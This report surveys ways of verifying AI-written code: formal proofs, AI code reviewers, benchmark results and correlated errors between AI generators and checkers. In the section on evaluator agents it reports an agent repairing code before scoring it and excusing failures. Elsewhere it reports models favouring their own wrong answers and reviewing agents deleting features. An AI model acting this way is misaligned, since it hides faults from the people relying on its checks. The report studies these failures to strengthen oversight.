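CompCert, a C compiler, has a similar proof of correctness. Other researchers tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to find cases where a compiler produces wrong code. The seL4 project's website quotes their finding that, as of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find such an error, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proof ruled out faults that ordinary development leaves behind.

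Although seL4 has a formal proof, the project still keeps test suites for function and performance, partly to test the code that the proof assumes to be correct.

### AI systems as proof writers

AI has quickly cut the labour of writing proofs, at least for small programs. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 problems in Lean. For each one, a model writes a formal specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. The best methods in 2025 completed one of the 161 problems.

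Models did better when people supplied the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave ordinary models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof, usually allowing five attempts. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The task sets differed, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Dafny and Verus pass much of the logic to an automatic solver, which saves work for whoever writes the proof but means trusting a much larger program than Lean's checker. On a simpler task, proving that existing Dafny programs were correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

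Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three coding agents on the CLEVER benchmark. The best agent completed 59 problems under the benchmark's own scoring. The researchers traced many of the failures to the benchmark itself. The reference specifications for 80 of its 161 problems were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings.

The agents did far better when they could prove their programs against their own specifications. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%) in at least one of two runs. This figure depends on the agent's own judgment that its specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected its work. The agents also had better tools than the 2025 systems, which were limited to ten minutes, so better models explain only part of the improvement.

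All of CLEVER's problems involve a single function. Sosso and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks cover multi-function programs and whole code repositories. Success rates on those could be much lower, because a proof about one part of a large system often needs facts about many others. However, models newer than Opus 4.6 are already available, and success rates like these have previously gone out of date within a year.

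Published figures on the cost of formal verification are incomplete. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. A company statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in model fees. The statement gives no figure for translating them into Lean, which is the cost relevant to verification.

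### Mistakes in specifications

The errors in CLEVER weaken the argument that people need only read the specification. Thakur and colleagues presented the benchmark as high-quality and curated, and had tried to exclude specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. If specialists got half of their short specifications wrong, a busy team's reading of a long one deserves limited trust.

Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 contained slips in the use of Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the author meant "if ... then". The online shop's refund rule shows how much this changes. A correct clause might be:

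- If the request comes within 30 days of delivery, the answer is yes.

With "and", it becomes:

- The request comes within 30 days of delivery, and the answer is yes.

The specification has to hold for every request, but a request on day 35 makes it false whatever the program answers, so no program can meet it. An agent will fail to find a proof, and someone will look into why.

The correct clause is incomplete. It doesn't cover late requests, so a function that approves every refund satisfies it. An agent can easily prove this, and nothing prompts anyone to look for the missing rule.

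The results on CLEVER show the same difference. Claude Code proved programs correct on 34 problems that had a faulty specification or helper definition. For all three agents, this happened more often when the mistake weakened the specification. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications.

Agents may be better than people at writing specifications. In its first run, Claude Code found only 10 mistakes of its own in 161 specifications, and with better instructions it found 2. But most of these mistakes were missing requirements, which a successful proof doesn't reveal.

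A person or a tool then has to check the agent's specifications. One method is to have two writers produce them independently and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. This method exposed most of the errors in CLEVER. Two other agents, running GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, judged the reference to be wrong in 76 and 62 of the 81 cases that the researchers had marked as faulty. Another study that Sosso and colleagues cite had used property-based testing and flagged only 18 problems.

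Two specifications that share a mistake will still match, and so will two that no program can satisfy. A difference doesn't always mean that one is wrong, either. On 13 problems, the agents' specifications never matched a sound reference because the English description allowed more than one reading. The differences were most often about which inputs the function should accept, and only someone who knows what the function is for can settle that.

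### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent mathematics shows which parts of verification a proof checker can take over when an AI system produces work faster than experts can read it. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express.

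Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

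Experts have to check results by hand when they haven't been formally verified. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been checked with Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

When a result has a Lean proof, nobody needs to search it for sign errors. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the manuscript claims, as the technology company noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. This means reading the statement and every definition it uses, since a wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. This usually takes much less work than reading the proof, and even less when the definitions come from mathlib, Lean's main library, because many other people already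 rely on them.

A Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the factors give −1 and the original expression gives 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem, which Lean confirmed.

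Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't argue that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

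Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so none can guarantee a faithful translation. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a perfect general method but gives no error rate for ordinary texts.

The gap between written explanation and formal proof matters less for software. People run the program, so they need a proof about that exact program, even if its documentation describes a different method. The gap matters more if the proof is about a simplified model and people run something else. The seL4 team closed a gap of this kind with a proof about machine instructions.

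### Keeping proofs up to date

As a long project changes, its proofs have to change too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, sees this as a strength. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* he describes changing a definition, rebuilding the project and using the compiler to find what broke. Reuse should also help. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues that work gets faster as more people contribute to Lean's library, because later researchers can use any result already in it.

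AI-written proofs may gain less from reusing intermediate results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's projects with mathlib. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving from proving a repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% for mathlib's. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of mathlib's. This doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, but it adds computing time and makes them harder for a person to follow when something breaks.

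Like an outdated test, a proof can also keep passing after the shop changes its refund period, if nobody updates the specification.

### How much there is to read

Now that AI can write many of the proofs, whether verification effort stays flat depends largely on how specifications grow. A large system has an internal specification for each part, but a person needs to read only the outer specification for the whole system and the definitions it uses. If an internal specification is wrong, either the overall proof will fail or the system will still meet its outer specification.

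Like the rules in property-based testing, that outer specification keeps growing for an online shop but hardly grows for a compiler. Readers of a compiler's specification still need formal descriptions of the programming language and the processor's instructions, which are long but don't get longer as the compiler improves.

For the shop, suppose again that an agent writes 100 lines of code for each hour of skilled human work. Suppose also that the outer specification is a fifth as long as the code and that a person can check 200 lines an hour.

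| Task length | Reading all the code | Reading the shop's specification | Reading a fixed 40-line specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 12 minutes |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 16 hours | 12 minutes |

With these numbers, formal verification cuts the shop's reading by four-fifths, but the remaining reading still grows tenfold. The one-fifth ratio is a guess, and benchmarks made of single functions offer little help in improving it. Some specifications are nearly as long as the program, so formal verification saves little reading in those cases.

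Advocates accept that specifications can be wrong. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, in which a client may have said something they didn't mean or left out something they needed. The group argues that the client at least knows the developers aren't at fault. This is an advantage because reviewers can put all their time into one document. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications and AI does the rest.

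Reviewers must also consider what the specification omits. The password check whose response time could reveal usernames would satisfy any specification that covered only its answers. Formal methods can deal with some problems of this kind. Klein and colleagues report proofs that seL4 correctly enforces access rights and controls how information flows between programs. But someone had to decide that those properties mattered and state them in logic, which gave reviewers more to check. Exact timing is harder because it depends on the processor, and seL4's proofs take the hardware as given. None of these proofs covers whether customers can find the refund button.

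## AI reviewers

A proof covers only what someone has stated in logic, but an AI reviewer can work from requirements in ordinary language. A language model given the shop's refund policy and the function that counts days from the order instead of from delivery has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch, even if nobody has written a test or rule for it. But its verdict is not guaranteed to be correct, so people have to measure how often it misses faults and raises false alarms.

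### How a review works

The simplest AI reviewer calls a language model once. The prompt contains a pull request's title, description and *diff* (the lines it adds and removes). The model returns a list of findings, each with a file, a line number, an explanation and usually a severity. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes a version in which a script then posts each finding as a comment beside the relevant line.

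A diff leaves out most of the surrounding code, so many AI reviewers also get the whole repository. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's own reviewer, that access to the repository works significantly better than the diff alone. But Kumar (2026) found in *SWE-PRBench* that adding context made all eight tested models perform worse. The results may differ because Kumar gave the models a fixed selection of extra code, whereas an agent that can search a repository reads only what it needs.

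A reviewer with tools can also run the code, but most reviewers seldom do. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running anything. Running code can settle questions that reading can't. In one review, Claude Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build a project and showed that the finished package lacked a required file.

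Some systems add a step to remove false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced one called Code Review, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs and rank them by severity. The engineer gets a summary comment and comments on specific lines, but a person still has to approve the change. Reviewers that only comment give people more to read. Others act as gates that accept or reject a change themselves, which can replace human reading.

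### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic says an average review by its AI code reviewer takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and that larger and more complex changes cost more. When the company used the reviewer on its own code, it reported findings in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

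The company reported these figures itself, and they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many bugs the changes contained. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious tenth of all bugs could also have very few findings marked incorrect. The false alarm rate is uncertain too, since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it.

In these figures, the number of findings grows more slowly than the number of lines. Changes under 50 lines average 0.5 findings, or more than 10 per thousand lines, while changes over 1,000 lines average 7.5 findings, or fewer than 7.5 per thousand. Large changes may contain fewer bugs per line, perhaps because many of their lines are routine, or the reviewer may miss a larger share of the bugs in large changes.

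### Detection of known bugs

To measure detection, researchers can take an old pull request that introduced a bug and see whether a reviewer finds it. Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built 1,000 such tasks from 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged. The AI reviewers were not told that each change contained a bug, and three language models voted on whether any finding matched the bug.

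The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs when only its top five comments were counted. It found 79.6% of the bugs human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%, so detection rates can go out of date quickly.

Reviewers that see only the diff do much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 known bugs, and the best found about a third. Eight of the nine had no tools, and their models were older or smaller than Opus 5. The ninth, Google's commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team could therefore be happy with a reviewer's comments even when the reviewer misses most of the bugs.

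Results also depend on how researchers score a review. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) has a coding agent revise the change based on the review, then runs a hidden test on the result. This avoids relying on a model's opinion, but the test can be too narrow. In one example, the review suggested increasing a field's maximum length but got no credit because the test required a different type of field.

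AI reviewers usually open the file containing a bug even when they fail to identify it. Across six leading models, Yang and colleagues found that agents opened that file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some reviewers trusted the author too much. In a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both described behavior that the code didn't implement, but every model accepted the claim.

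Detection was up to 25.5% lower on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company than on the open-source tasks. In the private tasks, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code during training.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole change

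A gate has to decide whether a change is good enough, not just list possible problems. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how well AI reviewers do this on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but after using stronger tests and rechecking the labels, the researchers counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The AI reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

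At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%), and each review cost about $0.12. At low effort, it accepted 67% of the wrong patches, and each review cost $0.04. In 18 of the 90 low-effort reviews, the model produced no reasoning before its verdict, and it accepted the patch every time.

If one patch in six is wrong before review, high-effort review raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. If half are wrong, as on tasks at the generator's 50% time horizon, it raises the share from 50% to only 67.5%.

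These results may make the reviewer look worse than it is. The patches had already passed one set of tests, so the easiest faults to detect were probably gone. An AI model also judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required what the failing test checked, so some of the supposed mistakes may have been reasonable decisions. The researchers develop a product that puts every change through an AI reviewer, but the results are not favorable to that approach.

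The 6% false alarm rate may not hold elsewhere either. It comes from only 35 correct patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The prompt also allowed rejection only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found in other tests that models often judged correct code to have failed its requirements. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports that about 90% of the findings from one earlier reviewer, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were wrong or irrelevant by the benchmark's standard.

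| Study | Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWR-Bench* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% of known issues | About 90% of findings |
| Kumar | Eight models, diff only | 15–31% of issues raised by people | Not comparable |
| Pereira and colleagues | Best of nine systems | About 33% of known bugs | Not comparable |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 with tools | 71.9% of known bugs | Not measured |
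| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 with tools, high effort | 55% of wrong patches | 6% of correct patches |

The rows give only a rough picture of progress because the studies used different tasks and definitions. For example, some issues that people raise in review are matters of taste, so an AI reviewer can miss many of them without missing a bug.

### Judging whole repositories

All of these studies concern changes to existing programs. *The Verification Horizon* describes a test on complete repositories, which are much larger and which AI systems had written from scratch. The Qwen Team used 104 tasks, each with a written specification, and collected up to four candidate repositories per task from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The team chose candidates whose scores varied widely on hidden tests from the original project.

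An *evaluator agent* turned the specification into a checklist, checked each item against the repository and gave the repository an overall score. The researchers compared these scores with the hidden test results. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, gave its highest score to the best candidate in 70.4% of tasks, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four candidates.

They also measured how well the evaluator ordered all the candidates, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. For every pair of candidates with different test scores on the same task, they checked whether the evaluator put the two in the same order:

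$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect evaluator scores 1, and random ordering scores about 0. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.579. If it gave no tied scores, it ordered about 79% of pairs correctly.

Averaged over all tasks, its choice scored 0.052 below the best candidate, where 1 is a perfect test score. It chose wrongly on 29.6% of tasks, so its wrong choices scored about 0.18 below the best candidate on average.

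The best of four candidates may still not be good enough to use. Under the evaluator's instructions, a score of 8 counted as passing, but the 139 repositories that Claude Opus 4.7 scored at 8 or above averaged only 0.615 on the hidden tests. Even the 30 it scored at 10 or above averaged 0.721. Some hidden tests may have required details that the specification left open, but someone who relied on the passing score would probably have accepted many faulty programs.

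### How the evaluators failed

The Qwen Team used a weaker model, Qwen-Plus, to study the causes of bad evaluations, and revised its instructions after finding each problem. At first, the evaluator often read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to expose real bugs. Once it ran more tests, it checked individual functions but not the whole program, so a repository could get a good score even if conflicting dependencies stopped it from working at all.

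The evaluator also sometimes repaired the code before scoring it, which hid the faults it was supposed to report. Sometimes it ran the repository's existing tests instead of writing its own, or dismissed failures by arguing that the program's behaviour was acceptable. It tended to read large parts of the code when it needed only the entry points and interfaces, which left less room for the relevant material.

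| Version | Main change to the instructions | Best candidate chosen | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests as well as reading the code | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| 2 | Check that the whole program works | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| 3 | Don't repair or excuse the work | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| 4 | Read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| 5 | Follow long lists of banned commands and extra procedures | 59.6% | 0.471 |

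The fifth version had the most detailed instructions but did worse than the fourth on most measures. According to the Qwen Team, this happened because the model could no longer follow so many rules coherently. Each rule also takes up space in the prompt and competes with the specification and code for the model's attention. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a similar problem with coding agents, which missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones when given a single huge instruction file.

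A stronger model might be able to follow the longer instructions. The drop of 7.8 percentage points may also be partly chance, since it amounts to only about eight of the 104 tasks and Kendall's tau hardly changed. Another model in the study, Qwen 3.7 Plus, varied by about 10 points between repeated runs.

### Review on longer tasks

Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detecting a bug fell by 41% for each increase of one standard deviation in the size of the diff, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, Claude Opus 5's average of 71.9% would fall to about 60% for a diff one standard deviation larger and 47% for a diff two standard deviations larger. These figures are rough because the estimate combines results from several models. Repository size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for diff size, which suggests that reviewing a long task in small pieces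 could help.

The median change in their open-source tasks had only 189 lines. If an agent writes 100 lines for each hour of skilled human work, as in the earlier examples, that is about two hours' work. The table shows what it would take to review longer tasks in pieces of that size, at $2.97 per review and assuming that a person spends three minutes on each of five comments per review.

| Task length | Lines | Reviews | Model fees | Comments | Human time |
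|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1,600 | 9 | $27 | 45 | 2.3 hours |
| 160 hours | 16,000 | 85 | $252 | 425 | 21 hours |

Even at Anthropic's prices, 85 reviews would cost about $1,300 to $2,100, which is small compared with $9,600 for 160 hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. But the human time grows almost in proportion to the task, and reviewing small pieces may miss faults that involve several pieces. Long tasks may also need more rounds of review and revision. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of 2,269 review tasks, found that models did worse as the number of rounds increased.

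Detection is a bigger problem than the fees. In the earlier illustration, even a one-hour task needed checks that together caught 80% of faults, and a 16-hour task needed 98.75%. Repeating the review doesn't raise detection that far. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change five times and an agent merge the results. This raised detection in the top five comments from 57.3% to 62.0%, at more than five times the cost. If each review had missed bugs independently, five together would have found about 98.6%. The merging agent may have discarded some correct findings, but the reviews probably missed many of the same bugs. A generator and its reviewer may also share blind spots.

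Asking for a longer, ranked list of findings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 5.3 percentage points at a slightly lower cost, but it did not improve Claude Opus 5's rate.

Letting an agent act on review findings could save human time, but agents also change code that needs no repair. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents by asking them to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When a separate rule checker first reported nothing to fix, all three models left the code alone in every run.

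## Errors shared by the generator and its checker

A generator and its checker can make the same mistakes, just as repeated reviews by one model can miss the same bugs. If a model misunderstands a library and writes faulty code, another copy of that model may share the misunderstanding and approve the code. Two systems' errors are *correlated* when they occur on the same items more often than expected by chance.

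### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability p². If their misses have correlation c, the probability is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + c\,p(1-p)$$

The correlation c between two checkers' misses is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checkers always miss the same faults. If each checker misses 20% of faults (p = 0.2), both miss the same fault in 4% of cases at c = 0 and 12% at c = 0.5. At c = 0.5, the second checker misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, compared with 20% of all faults.

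The value of adding more checkers depends on why their misses are correlated. For example, suppose one fault in nine is invisible to every checker of a certain type, and each such checker independently misses a tenth of the rest. Each checker then misses 20% of faults, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.5.

| Number of checkers | Faults that all miss, if independent | Faults that all miss, with the shared blind spot |
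|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

In the earlier illustration, a 16-hour task needed checks that together caught 98.75% of faults. Three independent checkers would reach that rate. Checkers with the shared blind spot could catch at most 88.9%, however many there were, which is enough only for tasks of up to about 1.8 hours.

Correlated errors also make agreement between checkers less informative. Suppose 50 of 100 results are bad, and each checker accepts 20% of the bad ones and all of the good ones. Two independent checkers would both accept 2 bad results, so 3.8% of the accepted results would be bad. At c = 0.5, they would both accept 6, or 10.7% of the accepted results. A team that assumed independence would underestimate the share of bad results by a factor of nearly three.

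### Programs written independently

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decides each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

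Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, and that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more easily, leaving faults that are more likely to be shared. If so, a first check could leave behind the faults that a second check is most likely to miss.

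Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had already cautioned that the result came from one small application and did not show that the method was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment using the original specification. Coding agents running models from several companies wrote 48 programs, in three languages, that passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from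 several agents.

Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

A larger study suggests that using different models helps more than changing the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models to write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, but only 24% when they all came from the same model. Varying the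 prompt made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong answers are probably more plausible than others, which would explain part of the agreement, but a checker that chooses the same wrong answer as the generator still won't catch the error.

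Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so better models won't necessarily be more independent checkers. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also studied the tendency of AI judges to favour models that resemble them.

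Kim and colleagues then used one model at a time as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. Comparing multiple-choice answers is much simpler than reviewing a program, so the effect may differ in size for code.

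Models can also be worse at spotting their own errors than other models' errors, even when they aren't told which model made them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in new conversations that did not identify the source. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when they were more similar to the model they checked.

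A checker that is a different model from the generator must still be capable enough to find errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a study of mathematical proofs and solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own work. But Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three checkers the study examined closely, marked most steps as correct whichever model had written them.

Checkers that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text, with three fast, low-priced language models on tasks such as scoring essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Sending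 Jev's least confident cases to one of these models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

In that study, an error meant a disagreement with human ratings. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, in which case the judges shared errors because they all lacked the same information.

Large panels of AI judges face the same problem. If k judges have an average error correlation of c, their votes carry about as much information as

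$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was worth 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

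### Review by a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared three ways of reviewing 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The pieces were code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewer was the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, or a model from another company.

Reviewing in a new conversation made little difference. The reviews' overall score, which combines the detection rate with the share of findings that were correct, rose from 27.1% to 28.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Using a different model for one of two reviews seemed to help more. Two reviews by Opus in new conversations found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

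However, GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could also be due to chance. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors per review than Opus did. The study is small, and nobody checked the accuracy of the program that matched findings to the planted errors.

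Song also measured the overlap between two reviewers' findings by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The average overlap was 52.2% between two Opus reviews in new conversations, and 37–46% between Opus and models from other companies.

These figures don't measure error correlation, because overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds. Two independent reviewers who each find 40% of errors have an expected overlap of 25%. If each finds 80%, the expected overlap is 67%, although their misses are still independent.

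Measuring correlation also requires counting the errors that both reviewers missed. In the mixed pair, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65 others. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.31, so the two models were far from independent, even though only 41% of the errors found by either model were found by both.

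### Causes and remedies

*Verification Mirage* found that errors caused by shared training can persist in a new conversation. The main remedy is a capable checker from a different model family, though the studies of panels suggest that this only partly solves the problem.

Shared context causes errors when the checker reads the same misleading material as the generator, such as the false description in the Selenium change. The remedy for these errors is to remove the generator's explanations and have the checker examine what the code does.

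The checker must still see the material that the work has to agree with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that its sources didn't contain the answer, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the reply found no fault, but the same judge caught the error when it could also read the sources.

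In one of their experiments, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 checked claims against source documents. Each judge's score was the average of the share of bad items it flagged and the share of good items it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57–59% without the documents and 78–80% with them, so access to the documents mattered far more than the choice of judge.

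Feedback from a judge without the necessary material can be worse than no feedback. In another experiment, language models revised answers that had to meet specific requirements, such as a particular format. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the revised answers met only 70%. Answers revised without any feedback met 87%, and those revised using a correct list of the failed requirements met 90%.

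Two capable models can also misread a task in the same way, even if they were trained differently and work in separate conversations. Ambiguous wording can cause this. Ron and colleagues found that the missile specification allowed two ways of comparing angles that could give different answers after rounding. As with formal specifications, comparing several models' independent readings of the task can expose differences for a person to settle. A person still has to catch any wrong assumption all the models share.

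### Why execution and proof are less exposed

Running a program shows what it does, regardless of what a model predicts. If a generator and an AI reviewer both wrongly treat a library function's results as ordered, a test can reveal that they aren't.

Tests can miss faults too, but running more random tests makes a miss less likely. A program that fails on 419 of a million random inputs has about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests, and a 98.5% chance with 10,000 tests. Each random input is an independent chance to expose the fault, whereas repeated AI reviews can keep missing it for the same reason. These percentages hold only if the expected answers are right. Ron and colleagues got theirs from a separate reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests of their own.

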